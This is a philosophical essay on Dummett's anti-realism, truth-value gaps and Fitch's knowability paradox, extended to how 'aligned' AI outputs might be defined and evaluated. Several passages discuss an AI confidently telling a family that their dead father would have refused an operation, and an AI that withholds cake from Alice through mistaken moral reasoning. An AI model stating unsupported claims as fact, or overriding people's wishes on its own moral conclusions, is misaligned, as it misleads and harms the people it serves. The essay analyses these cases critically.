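Wright illustrates the difference outside mathematics with the claim that intelligent, human-like life exists beyond our galaxy. We have good reason to think we will never be able to rule this out. If denying a claim means holding that no evidence could ever justify it, we can reject the denial. But we have no evidence that such life exists, so we cannot assert that it does.

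An anti-realist can sometimes deny that every statement of a given kind is true or false, rather than just decline to assert it. Brouwer developed a theory in which real numbers are sequences that a mathematician may go on generating without end, and in this theory he could prove that *not every* real number is either equal to zero or not equal to zero. But he could not name a number that was an exception, because line 8 would turn the example into a contradiction. So an anti-realist who denies bivalence in general still cannot say of any particular claim that it is neither true nor false.

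People now work with this logic every day, because some proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs, use a constructive system without built-in excluded middle. In *What can we mean?*, Restall returns to Dummett in light of this development and argues that constructive and classical reasoning are both coherent practices of asserting and inferring. If he is right, a mathematician can decline to assert excluded middle without being confused, and it is harder to argue, as Dummett did, that people who do assert it have misunderstood their own words.

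### Views on which there are gaps

Some views do allow statements that are neither true nor false. Following a suggestion of Dummett's, Wright offered one such view to anti-realists who want to keep classical logic for statements about the past. On this view, a statement about the past is true only if it holds in every acceptable history, meaning every consistent history that we now have no reason to doubt. Wright noted that this very probably yields actual exceptions to bivalence. If our evidence has no bearing on whether Dummett was in his room, some acceptable histories put him there and others do not, so neither "he was there" nor "he was not there" is true. But "he was there or he was not" is true, because one or the other holds in each history. Wright compared this to fiction, where an author might write that a character has either a brother or a sister and never decide which.

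This view keeps excluded middle and accepts truth-value gaps, whereas the intuitionist gives up excluded middle as a general law and rejects gaps. According to Fritz's review of *The Boundary Stones of Thought*, Ian Rumfitt also separates the two principles, arguing that an exception to bivalence is not automatically an exception to excluded middle.

One could extend the idea to the father by calling the sentence about him true only if he refuses on every way of filling out his character that fits the evidence. He refuses on some and agrees on others, so neither the sentence nor its negation is true. This view is consistent, but it lets a statement become true or stop being true as evidence comes and goes, a drawback Wright mentions for the past. It also depends on a particular definition of truth, which Dummett's argument about use doesn't supply. If that argument works, it shows that truth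 does not go beyond what people could recognise, but not that a claim fails to be true whenever our present evidence leaves it open.

Charles Travis has argued for truth-value gaps on other grounds. In an example that Wallace discusses, Max says "Zoë is at home", and nobody knows that Zoë has just died in her living room. It would be odd to say that Max said something true, since he did not mean that there was a corpse in the house. It would be almost as odd to say that he was wrong because she was somewhere else. Travis concludes that what Max said is neither true nor false, and that this could happen to any of us, because nothing we do in uttering a sentence settles in advance how it applies to every situation. But when we use a sentence in the ordinary way, we assume that things will go smoothly enough for it to be true or false. So Travis thinks Dummett should have given up both principles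 or neither.

Wallace replies that an anti-realist can accept the point about Zoë. The anti-realist can still claim that, if nothing has gone wrong with the words, no statement is neither true nor false, though we may not assume that each is one or the other. This answer seems sufficient. Anyone who walks into the living room can see everything there is to see about Zoë, and the difficulty is in describing it. The words fit the father's case well enough, but there is nothing to see.

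### Could anyone prove that a claim is undecidable?

A claim is undecidable, in Dummett's sense, if we lack a sure method of settling it. It would be *absolutely* undecidable if no possible proof could settle it either way. Goldbach's conjecture is undecidable for now, but an intuitionist can never know that it, or any other mathematical claim, is absolutely undecidable.

Suppose a mathematician proves that no proof of P is possible. On the intuitionist reading of "not", she has proved "not P". To show that P is absolutely undecidable, she would also have to prove that no proof of "not P" is possible, which would contradict her own result. So an anti-realist about mathematics can never produce an example of an absolutely undecidable claim.

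Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone proved that nobody could ever find a counterexample. We know how to test whether any given even number is a counterexample, so none could be one, and the conjecture would be proved. Suppose instead that someone proved that the conjecture has no proof. An intuitionist would count that as a refutation, though she might not learn from it which even number fails.

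Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not provide counterexamples, because intuitionists mean a proof by any correct method, not just a derivation from one fixed list of axioms. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, leaves some arithmetical sentences neither provable nor refutable *in that system*. But mathematicians can reason outside the system, and they can often prove the sentence Gödel constructed by arguing that the axioms are consistent.

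An intuitionist can agree that perhaps nobody will ever find a proof or a counterexample, if only because people may lose interest or die out, but not that both might be impossible, because she has a proof that they are not. So it is wrong to say that, for her, there might be no proof and no counterexample.

### What does "not" mean for Jones and the father?

The eight-line proof does not mention numbers, so it also applies to Jones and the father if "not" obeys the same rules in claims about them. The important rule, used in lines 5 and 8, is that we may deny whatever leads to a contradiction. It is harder to say when evidence, rather than proof, entitles us to deny an ordinary claim.

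Wright considered a rule that lets us assert "not P" when we are justified in claiming that no investigation could ever justify P. During the Cold War, Britain planned to give the public about four minutes' warning of a nuclear attack. Wright worried that the rule would entitle people who heard the warning to deny almost every claim that was still open, since no one would be left to investigate. He also mentioned a different rule that John Skorupski had suggested to him: we may assert "not P" when what we know, together with the supposition that P, leads to an absurdity. Under this rule, the warning would not entitle anyone to deny that there is life on other planets.

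Skorupski's rule seems to give a better result for the father. Nothing absurd follows from supposing that he would have refused the operation, so his family may not deny that he would have. But suppose the family somehow knew that no one could ever have recognised that he would have refused, and also accepted that any truth could be recognised. Then supposing that he would have refused would imply that someone could have recognised it, which contradicts what they know. This absurdity would allow them to deny that he would have refused.

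For an anti-realist who keeps the rules of the proof, if the family can know that no evidence was ever possible, then both the AI's sentence and "he would have agreed" are false. If they cannot know this, because a forgotten letter or a doctor's note might still turn up, they are not entitled to assert that the AI's sentence is true or that it is false. A real family will nearly always be in this second position, because only whoever made up the example can stipulate that there is nothing to find.

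An anti-realist could avoid both results by saying that "not" means something stronger in ordinary life, so that we would need evidence of cowardice to deny that Jones was brave. He would then have to give up line 5, because a contradiction would no longer be enough for a denial, and the proof would no longer rule out gaps. Wright regarded the right account of "not" for ordinary claims as an open question. So the argument against "neither" is conclusive for intuitionistic mathematics, but for everyday claims it depends on keeping the rule that a contradiction is enough for a denial, which most people use without thinking about it.

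### The father under each definition

Applying this to alignment is an extrapolation, and it requires deciding what "misaligned" means. Suppose first that an output is misaligned if and only if it is not aligned. The table shows the result for the AI's claim that the father would have refused.

| Definition of "aligned" | What decides the status | The sentence about the father | What we may say about its status |
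|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator has approved the output (actual approval) | A verdict that someone has given | Aligned if the family approved it, misaligned if they rejected it | Settled, as for any rated output, and anyone can look it up |
| The evaluator would approve the output (idealised approval) | What she would say with more time, information, help or reflection | She might withhold approval because the AI had no grounds, or give it because the sentence is kind | We may not assume that it is settled |
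| The claim is true (read realistically, with bivalence) | What the father would have done | It meets the condition if he would have refused and fails it otherwise | Settled, but no one can ever learn which |

Dummett's argument applies to the second row, because "she would approve it" has the same form as "he would have refused". How serious this is depends on how carefully the definition specifies the evaluator. If it says that she approves only claims for which the AI had grounds, she clearly would not approve this one. If it says only that she is wise and well informed, and kindness and caution would lead her to opposite verdicts, there may be nothing that settles whether she would approve it.

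An anti-realist can also accept the definition by truth. She will say that the sentence passes if it is true, but unlike the realist, she will not say that it must already have passed or failed.

She cannot say in either case that the output has no alignment status. If P in the proof is "this output is aligned", line 8 rules out denying "this output is aligned or it is not aligned". Saying that the output has no determinate alignment status is such a denial if it means that the output is neither. Dummett's argument would entitle her to say that we may not assume that the output is aligned or misaligned. To claim that it is neither, she would need a different argument, such as the one from acceptable histories, and would have to defend the definition of truth that came with it.

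An output can be neither aligned nor misaligned if "misaligned" means more than "not aligned". A definition might call an output aligned if the evaluator would approve it and misaligned if she would *reject* it. An output she would neither approve nor reject then falls into a third category. This doesn't require bivalence to fail, since it may be true that she would do neither.

Two-way definitions have their own problem, because failing to approve a claim is not the same as approving its negation. Suppose the family asks the AI whether their father would have refused, and the evaluator approves only what the evidence supports. The evidence supports neither "he would have refused" nor "it is not the case that he would have refused", so she approves neither. If every output she does not approve is misaligned, both answers are misaligned, although a realist will insist that one of them is true.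 This is not a contradiction, because "misaligned" here does not mean "false". But we can't infer that one answer is right because the other is misaligned, or that there is no fact about the father because both are misaligned.

An anti-realist who follows Dummett should object to a formal definition of alignment that gives every output a 1 or a 0. In constructive mathematics, saying that a function assigns 1 to the aligned outputs and 0 to all the others implies that each output is one or the other, and that one could in principle work out which. Nobody has shown that there is such a function for outputs like the one about the father. If uncheckable outputs had no status, one could repair the definition by leaving them out of the count or giving them a third value. But a third value would not meet the anti-realist's objection unless someone could also say which outputs should receive it.

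## Who counts among those who could verify a claim?

Anti-realists hold that a claim can be true only if people could recognise its truth. The claims this puts in doubt depend on who these people are, where they may stand and how much they may know. Suppose the AI reports that the diamond was in the vault at noon, and a fire later destroys the vault and every recording. Nobody can check the report now, but a guard inside the vault at noon could have. If only present evidence counts, we may not assume that the report is either true or false. If it is enough that a guard could have looked, the fire matters much less.

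### Dummett's two answers

Dummett's early answer was that only evidence open to us counts, which for the past means present memories and traces. Moretti's *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past* illustrates the consequence with a fossil whose discovery makes it true that a dinosaur was once here. If the fossil later disappears and everyone forgets it, nothing makes the statement true any longer. This repelled Dummett because it removes past events "not merely from our knowledge, but from reality itself".

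Dummett changed his answer in *Truth and the Past* (2004), a move towards realism that Salis's *Giustificazionismo e passato* (2015) calls unprecedented. One reason was his view that meaning belongs to a community. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he asked whether *we* can verify a statement, and he counted the dead among us. A statement that an event took place can therefore remain true after the event's last witness dies.

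Another reason came from logic, since a valid argument has to carry truth from its premises to its conclusion even when nobody can check the conclusion by looking. Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that nobody could cross all the bridges of Königsberg without crossing one of them twice. Suppose an observer at each bridge went home as soon as she saw a certain walker cross it. If the observers later compared notes, without any record of the times, they could establish that he had crossed every bridge. It would follow that he had crossed some bridge twice, though no one saw him do it. If a statement were true only when someone still had the means of observing its truth, this valid argument would lead from a truth to something untrue. Dummett concluded that truth must include what people *could have* verified, as these observers could have by staying at their posts.

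Under his later definition, a report of an observable event is true if and only if an observer suitably placed in space and time would have observed the event. The observer may be any creature we might be able to communicate with, and she may use instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the claim that Julius Caesar's heart skipped a beat as he crossed the Rubicon. Presumably nobody was monitoring his heart, but a companion with a heart monitor would have known whether it did.

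This does not yet make the claim about Caesar true or false. "She would have seen his heart skip a beat" is a claim about what would have happened, and Dummett held that such a claim is true only if there are grounds for it. He called it a realist assumption that there is always a definite truth about what an absent observer would have seen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the later definition to give every statement about prehuman times a determinate truth value, but the passages Moretti quotes contradict this reading.

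Moretti argues that, on Dummett's view, past events still stop being part of reality once nobody has grounds for asserting them. Suppose a woman comes home to find her parrot dead and its feathers in the cat's claws. She has good grounds for saying that anyone in the room would have seen the cat kill it. Once she has cleaned up and everyone has forgotten, no grounds remain, so Dummett can no longer treat the killing as real, according to Moretti. A defender could answer that the woman once had grounds, and that if truth depends on what people could have established at any time, the claim stays true even after we lose the right to assert it. Dummett seems entitled to this answer, since he counted the dead among those who could verify a claim, but it doesn't help with Caesar's heartbeat, for which nobody ever had grounds.

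In 2005 Dummett wrote that a statement with no possible grounds for or against it "will not be either true or false", although we could never know this. That goes beyond his usual refusal to assume that such a statement is true or false, and it is hard to reconcile with his principle that no statement is neither true nor false.

### Good enough conditions

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that truth is an idealisation of rational acceptability. On this view, to call a statement true is to say that people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions for judging it. Like a frictionless surface, these conditions are an idealisation. We cannot reach them, or even be certain that we have come close enough. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, recounts that many readers took Putnam to mean a single final state of inquiry in which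 people could answer every question. Putnam later rejected that idea as a fantasy and said that good conditions differ from one statement to the next. For example, to judge whether there is a chair in his study, he should look in the study with the lights on, with normal eyesight and a clear mind.

Definitions of this form have a logical flaw, because bringing about the ideal conditions may change the fact in question. Take the claim that nobody will ever be in ideal conditions for judging anything. The definition makes this claim true if and only if people in ideal conditions would believe it. But people in ideal conditions would see that it was false, so the definition implies that someone will one day reach such conditions, which should not follow from a definition of truth.

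Wright's repair is to compare truth with belief only within the imagined situation. If someone judged the claim under good enough conditions, it would be true if and only if she believed it. He adds that we must say what those conditions are, starting from our ordinary idea of how to check such a claim. Otherwise "good enough" could just mean "whatever it takes to get the answer right", and even the most extreme realist could accept the formula.

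By 1994 Putnam had stopped defending his account. His example was the sentence "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe", about an American murder case of 1892. He said that it may well be true even if we can never establish it, and that it would be true simply because she killed them. Wright thinks that Putnam could have said this without giving up the link between truth and good conditions for judging. A witness in the house would have been in a good position to judge, as was Lizzie Borden herself. It doesn't matter that we can't go back to the house, or that a witness would have said "she is killing them" where we say "she killed them". Similarly, a man who hears that someone is standing behind him can check by turning round, although the person is then no longer behind him.

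### Superassertibility and knowability

Wright also proposed the notion of superassertibility. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, roughly defines a statement as superassertible if some available information warrants it and it would remain warranted after any achievable addition to that information. The warrant must be one that people can actually get, so nobody has to reach an ideal state.

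If "available" means available from where we are, this test is stricter about the past than Dummett's later one. We may never be able to find out anything that would warrant a verdict on Lizzie Borden, in which case neither "she did it" nor "she did not do it" is superassertible, although a witness would have known. Edwards raises a different problem, that many tests are not sure-fire even under ideal conditions.

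Hoffmann, in *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, argues that a claim can be true without being superassertible, because we can conceive of truths that no information would ever warrant. His examples are a creature that once lived at some unreachable place and time, the exact contents of a black hole, and the simultaneous position and momentum of a quantum particle. He considers conceivability to be fallible evidence of possibility.

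The examples vary in strength. On many interpretations of quantum mechanics, a particle does not have an exact position and momentum at the same time, so there may be no hidden truth. Someone who fell into the black hole might see some of what was there, although she could never report it. The extraterrestrial is the best of the three, but Dummett would ask what conceiving of it involves beyond imagining somebody who sees it. Hoffmann considers the related reply that the examples only express a realist idea of truth we already had. He answers that this shows at most that the evidence could mislead us. That is a fair answer to someone who merely raises the possibility, but Dummett gave an argument that the evidence does mislead us.

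In *The Taming of the True*, the philosopher Neil Tennant (1997) defends the principle that every truth is knowable and extends anti-realism from mathematics to language in general. The principle needs some restriction, because nobody could know a truth such as "it rained here and no one will ever know that it did". Tennant (2002) reports that Dummett dealt with such cases by applying the principle only to basic statements, which contain no grammatically simpler statements. The word "knowable" also leaves the knower's position open. Tennant's principle gives much the same results as superassertibility if she has to start from our evidence, and results closer to those of Dummett's later view if she can be in any position.

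### Six kinds of claim

None of these philosophers was writing about the output of AI systems, so the table below is an extrapolation. "Open" means that an anti-realist who accepts the answer at the head of the column cannot assume that the claim is either true or false.

| What the AI claims | Evidence open to us (early Dummett) | A well-placed observer (later Dummett) | Good enough conditions (Putnam, with Wright's repair) | Superassertibility (Wright) |
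|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded past: Caesar's heart skipped a beat at the Rubicon | Open: no trace survives | Open: someone with a monitor could have told, but we have no grounds for saying what she would have found | Could be true without our ever knowing, because we can describe the good position | Open: nothing we could learn would warrant either answer |
| Beyond reach: a star outside the observable universe has seven planets | Open: no signal about them reaches us | Open: someone there could count them, but we have no grounds for a number | Could be true without our ever knowing, because someone there could count | Open: nothing we could learn bears on the number |
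| Bare counterfactual: the father would have refused the operation | Open: he left no evidence | Open: there was no refusal for anyone to see | Open: we can't describe a position from which anyone could tell | Open: there is no warrant to start from |
| Undecided mathematics: Goldbach's conjecture is true | Open until someone finds a proof or a counterexample | Open: a proof would settle it, and standing elsewhere does not help | Open: we have no guarantee of a proof or a counterexample | Open, but a correct proof would survive anything we learned later |
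| Another mind: an AI says that it is in distress | Open: people disagree about what its behaviour shows | Open: only the AI could be well placed, and only if it has experiences | Open until someone can say which conditions would be good enough | Open unless some warrant would survive everything we could learn about the system |
| Morality: it is wrong to lie to a dying patient | Depends on the reasons people can now give | Does not apply directly: nobody observes wrongness as they observe a heartbeat | Depends on what makes a moral judge well placed | True if the case for it would survive all further moral argument |

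We can have grounds for some claims about a star that is out of reach. A reader commenting on an article published by Forethought, a research organisation, explains why we are confident that stars go on existing after they pass beyond the edge of the observable universe. That edge depends on how fast things recede from us and how fast information travels, and physics gives us no reason to think anything special happens there. Dummett's later view allows such indirect grounds, but they support only the general claim that the star still exists, not a claim about how many planets it has.

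Putnam's example was the claim that there are no intelligent extraterrestrials. No search could establish it, because there is always somewhere else to look. Wright replies that a good theory of how intelligent life arises, together with enough information about the distribution of matter in the universe, might warrant the claim without a search. A realist who thinks the claim still can't be verified must hold either that no such theory is possible or that a perfect theory could still happen to be wrong.

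Claims about another mind are difficult because it is disputed who is well placed to verify them. *Anti-realist semantics* (1982) describes understanding a statement as mastery of its use. If we can experience what would make the statement true, this mastery includes being able to recognise it when well placed. We learned to talk about distress from people and animals, whose behaviour we treat as good evidence of it. An AI that has learned from human writing could produce the same words whether or not it felt anything. If it has experiences, it may itself be the well-placed observer, but if it has none, there was no such observer. So appealing to what a well-placed observer would have known doesn't help unless we already know whether the AI has experiences.

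Superassertibility works best for moral claims. In *Realism pure and simple*, Wright (1994) derives it by generalising from the standards of acceptability internal to an area of discourse, which for moral talk would be the standards by which people already judge moral arguments. A critic who thinks that all moral claims are false must then show either that accepted moral opinions hardly ever meet those standards, or that moral truth requires more than continuing to meet them however much people learn. An AI's moral claim could therefore be true without depending on a moral fact that nobody could detect, and people could look for objections to it in the ordinary way.

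### Too much work and too little evidence

Some claims are uncheckable only because checking them would take too long. Chess under tournament rules is a finite game, so there is a fact about whether White can force a win from the opening position, and a complete search would reveal it. The search is far beyond any human or existing computer, but people understand each step, and a mind with enough speed and memory would finish.

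Caesar's heartbeat is uncheckable for a different reason. Suppose two possible histories differ only in whether his heart skipped a beat, and everything anyone could observe today is the same in both. However well an AI reasons from that evidence, it will reach the same conclusion in both histories, so any definite answer will be wrong in one of them. A more intelligent AI could still find evidence of events we thought had left no trace, for example in old pollen or damaged manuscripts.

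More reasoning power would help us settle undecided mathematics. Dummett noted that a method for settling a mathematical question, if one exists, is always available, whereas the chance to check an ordinary claim can pass. A more powerful AI may settle Goldbach's conjecture next year, but more reasoning will not settle what the father chose, because he left nothing to reason from.

One could give the verifier unlimited knowledge as well as unlimited reasoning power. Moretti observes that an anti-realist who defined truth by what an omniscient being could justify would not have to say that the past vanishes. Dummett argued that omniscience is compatible with anti-realism, since an omniscient being would know every truth without every statement having to be true or false. But Moretti doubts that Dummett would have defined truth this way, because Dummett wanted to explain what *our* sentences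 mean and thought that we give them meaning through what beings with limited powers can recognise.

### Can an AI be the verifier?

Dummett's later definition counts as an observer any creature we might be able to communicate with, and people already communicate with AI systems. It is doubtful whether an AI is a "creature" in his sense, but the definition doesn't require an observer to have human powers.

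We could treat the AI as an instrument, like a telescope. Astronomers recognise more with a telescope than without one, and they trust it because they understand how it works and have compared it with other ways of looking. On this view, human beings still do the verifying. Alternatively, we could count the AI as a member of the community, so that what it recognises counts even when no human being can follow its reasons. Far fewer truths would then be hidden. In the vault case, the pattern in thousands of sensor readings that no person could interpret would be evidence open to "us", even on Dummett's early view, though human beings would have to trust the AI's report of it.

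People take one another's word all the time, as the observers do in Dummett's story of the bridges. Any of those observers could have stood at another's bridge and seen the walker for herself, but humans could not take the AI's place in the same way.

Loar's *Truth Beyond All Verification* (1987) explains why it matters who counts as a verifier. George Berkeley held that what God perceives makes our statements about ordinary objects true or false. Loar points out that if what happens in God's mind does not depend on our ability to verify it, Berkeley's theory is still realist in the sense that concerns Dummett. By the same reasoning, if truth depended on what an AI could recognise and humans had no way to check its verdicts, a claim could be true even if no human could recognise that it was. We would then face Dummett's question of how human speakers learned what it is for such a claim to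 be true.

The question has a good answer in the diamond case. We know what it is for a diamond to be in a vault because people can go into vaults and look. The sensor pattern is indirect evidence, which on Dummett's later view is sound when it assures us that someone well placed would have had direct evidence. The AI helps us find out something that a human observer could have seen. In the father's case, there is no direct evidence that the AI's verdict could stand in for.

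In his Gifford Lectures of the 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dummett argued that the world as it is in itself can only be the world as God apprehends it. But he meant a being whose knowledge *constitutes* the way things are. An AI, by contrast, can be wrong about the diamond, so we need some reason to trust it.

### Testing on questions we can check

One proposal for earning that trust comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog calls it "the Carl plan" in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest article for Forethought. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. The systems might differ in how much they rely on intuition, or in how they weigh a theory's simplicity against its fit to the data. The developers would then compare them on questions with checkable answers,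 in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would put the uncheckable questions to whichever system did best and trust its answers.

A realist can reasonably argue that if a claim beyond the evidence is true in the same sense as any other claim, then a way of reasoning that leads to the truth where we can check may well do so where we cannot. People seem to rely on this already. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that a leprechaun did not appear in his bedroom two minutes ago, make himself some soup and vanish. He cannot check this, so he relies on habits of reasoning that work elsewhere. He gives odds of perhaps 60% that people could, at least in principle, create AI systems able to answer important moral questions correctly.

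He also says the plan could fail if good reasoning about checkable questions is mostly a matter of finding simple theories that fit the data, while good moral reasoning depends on starting from the right intuitions. He suggests combining the views of several successful systems to reduce the effect of any one system's peculiarities. In the comments published by Forethought, one reader replies that we could also ask whether the systems' basic standards of reasoning are plausible in themselves. According to another comment, we could test the systems on uncheckable questions whose answers we are already confident about. This would help weed out bad methods, but it assumes that our confident answers are right.

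The anti-realist asks what it means to call the winning method reliable when it answers an uncheckable question. On checkable questions, it means that the method's answers are usually correct. If two methods do equally well on these but disagree about Caesar's heartbeat, no further test of that kind could separate them, and the anti-realist sees no reason to assume that one of them is right. The realist will say that one of them is mistaken about Caesar, which is consistent, but the test results give no reason to prefer either method.

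Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, describes a related danger. Designers build an AI to discover moral facts, but there are none. The AI might settle on the Golden Rule, conclude that Alice doesn't want cake because she would rather other people had none, and so keep it from her. Worley recommends that designers not assume either that moral facts exist or that they don't. A strong record in mathematics and forecasting wouldn't show whether an AI had made this kind of mistake.

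Realists and anti-realists may still accept some of the same results from the plan, while disagreeing about why it worked. Suppose very different methods converge on a moral conclusion that no further argument or information would overturn. A realist can take the convergence as evidence that the conclusion is true. An anti-realist who understands moral truth as superassertibility can say that a conclusion with such a warrant *is* true.

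In the father's case, the plan offers little to either of them. Developers could test a system on people who were actually offered surgery and reward it for predicting who refused. If 30% of the patients like him refused, a well-trained system would give a probability of about 30% rather than a definite answer, because it would be penalized for more confidence than the evidence supports. The AI that told the family he "would have refused the operation" would have scored badly on the cases that could be checked.

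## Could there be aligned outputs that no evaluator could approve?

A short proof by the American logician Frederic Fitch gives strong reason to doubt that a generous enough choice of evaluator would close the gap between approval and truth. Someone who defines alignment by approval might hope that if we put a guard in the vault and a friend at Socrates' bedside, every true claim would become one that some evaluator could approve.

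If approval defines alignment, the answer is no, because an output that no evaluator could approve is not aligned. Under the definition by truth, the answer depends on whether a claim could be true, and unobjectionable in every other way, even though no possible evaluator could approve it.

### A truth that no one could know

Fitch published the proof in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), an anonymous referee had sent it to him in 1945, and in 2005 researchers identified the referee as the logician Alonzo Church. Philosophers now call it the Church–Fitch argument. It became well known in the 1970s, when W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn argued that it refutes the view that people can verify every truth.

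Suppose Socrates did sneeze in his sleep that night, and no one has ever known or ever will. A friend at the bedside could have known that he sneezed. But no one could know the claim "Socrates sneezed that night, and no one ever knows that he did", because anyone who knew the first half would make the second half false.

The general proof aims to show that if there is a truth no one ever knows, then not every truth can be known.

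1. Suppose that P is true and that no one ever knows that P.
2. Then "P, and no one ever knows that P" is true.
3. If someone could know any given truth, someone could know the claim in line 2.
4. Suppose that someone does know it. She then knows that P, and she also knows that no one ever knows that P.
5. Since she knows that no one ever knows that P, it is true that no one ever knows that P.
6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, because she herself knows that P.
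7. So no one could know the claim in line 2, and this contradicts line 3.

Line 4 relies on the assumption that knowing a conjunction means knowing its parts, and line 5 on the assumption that people can know only what is true. The step from line 6 to line 7 relies on the assumption that whatever logic shows to be contradictory is impossible. If K means "someone at some time knows that", the core of the proof is that K(P and not KP) implies KP and K(not KP), which implies the contradiction KP and not KP.

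Anyone who accepts these assumptions and classical logic must either admit that some truths are unknowable or hold that every truth is known by someone at some time. Timothy Williamson regards the result as an embarrassment to anti-realists, not a paradox, since common sense doesn't imply that we could know everything. Others find it puzzling that the modest view that truth depends on what people *could* know so quickly implies the absurd view that it depends on what they *do* know.

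### The same proof for approval

Applying the proof to approval is an extrapolation. Let "approve" mean "endorse as correct", and suppose that for every true claim, there is an evaluator who could approve it. Suppose also that P is true but no evaluator ever approves it. Then some evaluator, say Ann, could approve the claim "P, and no evaluator ever approves P". If she did, she would approve both P and "no evaluator ever approves P".

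The contradiction for knowledge arose because people can know only truths. Approval can be mistaken, so Ann may simply have approved something false. To get a contradiction for approval, we need only assume that no evaluator approves both P and "no evaluator ever approves P", which is much weaker than assuming that evaluators never make mistakes.

In *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, Fan (2026) notes that a version of the proof for belief needs only a similar assumption: if you believe that you do not believe something, then you do not believe it. This holds for anyone whose beliefs are consistent and who is aware of what she believes, and we can reasonably expect both of an idealised evaluator. Given this assumption, no evaluator could approve the claim about P. The principle that every true claim could be approved by some evaluator therefore fails, unless every true claim is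 in fact approved by some evaluator.

Real raters are less careful. A tired rater might read the whole sentence, find P plausible, and click "approve" without noticing that her click makes the second half false. If we drop the assumption that raters are careful, the principle survives, because someone could approve the sentence, though only by mistake.

Anyone who wants approval to track the truth can ask instead whether, for every true claim, some evaluator could *correctly* approve it, meaning that she approves it and it is true. Fitch's reasoning works for anything that, like knowledge, applies only to truths and applies to the parts of a conjunction whenever it applies to the whole. Correct approval meets both conditions, provided that approving a conjunction means approving its parts. So if every true claim could be correctly approved, some evaluator already approves each one, however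 careless the evaluators are.

The assumption that approving a whole means approving each of its parts is the one to question with real ratings. A rater may prefer one of two long answers and still dislike a sentence in it. The assumption fits an evaluator who checks whether a claim is correct, but not one who gives an overall mark. It can be disputed even for knowledge, although Williamson and Mark Jago have constructed versions of the paradox that don't need it.

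### Adding a second evaluator

Defining alignment by the approval of a panel instead of one evaluator removes some difficulties. *Unknown Truths and Unknowable Truths* (2023) points out that Bob may be able to know a truth that Ann could not know because it concerns her own ignorance. He could likewise approve "P, and Ann never approves P". But he could not approve "P, and no one on the panel ever approves P" without making it false.

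Panels also have a problem, which Fan traces to the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone. If every truth is known to at least one of two people, then one of them knows every truth. The same reasoning applies to approval. Suppose Ann does not approve some truth P and Bob does not approve some truth Q. Then "P and Q" is true, but neither of them approves it, because approving it requires approving both parts. So if every truth has an approver on a panel of Ann and Bob, one of them must approve every truth.

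An AI might write a report that combines a correct reading of an X-ray with a correct account of tax law, and the panel's radiologist and its accountant might each be unable to endorse the whole. They can easily solve this by splitting the report or explaining their halves to each other. Still, this is a more realistic way than Fitch's paradox for a correct output to go without approval, and none of the report's claims refers to its own approval.

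Requiring unanimity has a similar weakness. Humberstone showed that if everything two people both believe is true, then at least one of them has only true beliefs. Suppose Ann wrongly approves P and Bob wrongly approves Q. If each also approves whatever obviously follows from what they approve, both will approve "P or Q", which is false. So if evaluators reason this way, requiring both to approve keeps out every falsehood only if one of them never approves a falsehood.

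### Does a change of logic help?

Williamson showed in *Intuitionism disproved?* (1982) that anti-realists can withstand Fitch's argument by adopting intuitionistic logic. Fitch's proof rules out P being true without anyone ever knowing it. A classical logician concludes that if P is true, someone knows it. An intuitionist may conclude only that if P is true, it is not the case that no one ever knows it.

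The intuitionist can therefore say, without contradicting herself, that there are no unknown truths and also that not all truths are known. This sounds odd, but she could never give an example of an unknown truth, because to assert "P, and no one ever knows that P" she would need a proof of P, and then she would know it. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) goes further and argues that the intuitionist faces no paradox, and that there seems to be one only when her notion of truth is misread as the classical one. In 2009 Dummett accepted the intuitionistic conclusion as the best statement of his own view.

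Anti-realism implies that if no one ever knows that P, then P is not the case, which is uncomfortable outside mathematics. Suppose nobody ever knows whether a sparrow landed on a certain roof this morning. Then no sparrow landed there, and by the same reasoning it is not the case that none did. These conclusions contradict each other, so the anti-realist has to deny that there is any question whose answer no one ever knows, as Philip Percival argued in 1990. She may still say that not every question gets answered, which is a weaker claim in her logic.

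The intuitionistic reply also applies to approval, but its consequence is even harder to accept there. Suppose an engineer deletes a sensor log that nobody has opened. We have excellent evidence that no evaluator will ever approve either "the log held an even number of readings" or its negation. If so, the sweeping principle and the assumption about evaluators together imply that both claims are false, which is a contradiction even in intuitionistic logic. A supporter of the principle would have to deny what the engineer has every reason to believe. Whether anyone has approved something is usually a matter of record, so it is difficult to say that nobody could be entitled to this belief.

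### Narrowing the principle

Neil Tennant replies by restricting the principle. He calls a claim *Cartesian* if one can suppose without contradiction that someone knows it, and he holds only that Cartesian truths are knowable. "P, and no one ever knows that P" is not Cartesian, so the proof cannot apply the restricted principle to it. The corresponding principle for approval would be that every true claim could be approved by some evaluator if its approval involves no contradiction.

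Critics have called the restriction ad hoc, because the only obvious reason for it is to avoid the paradox. Tennant answers that philosophers often refine a principle in response to counterexamples. Williamson tried to show that the principle leads to a contradiction even with the restriction. Let P be the claim that there is a fragment of Roman pottery at a certain spot, and suppose that P is true but no one ever knows it. Let *n* be the number of books now on Williamson's desk. Because no one ever knows that P, two claims are true: "P, and if anyone ever knows that P, then *n* is even", and the same claim with "odd". If someone could know the first claim, then *n* could be even, and if someone could know the second, *n* could be odd. But *n* is a fixed number, so these can't both be possible. Tennant replies that one of the two claims is not Cartesian after all. If there are 13 books, knowing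 the claim about "even" would imply that 13 is even, which is a contradiction.

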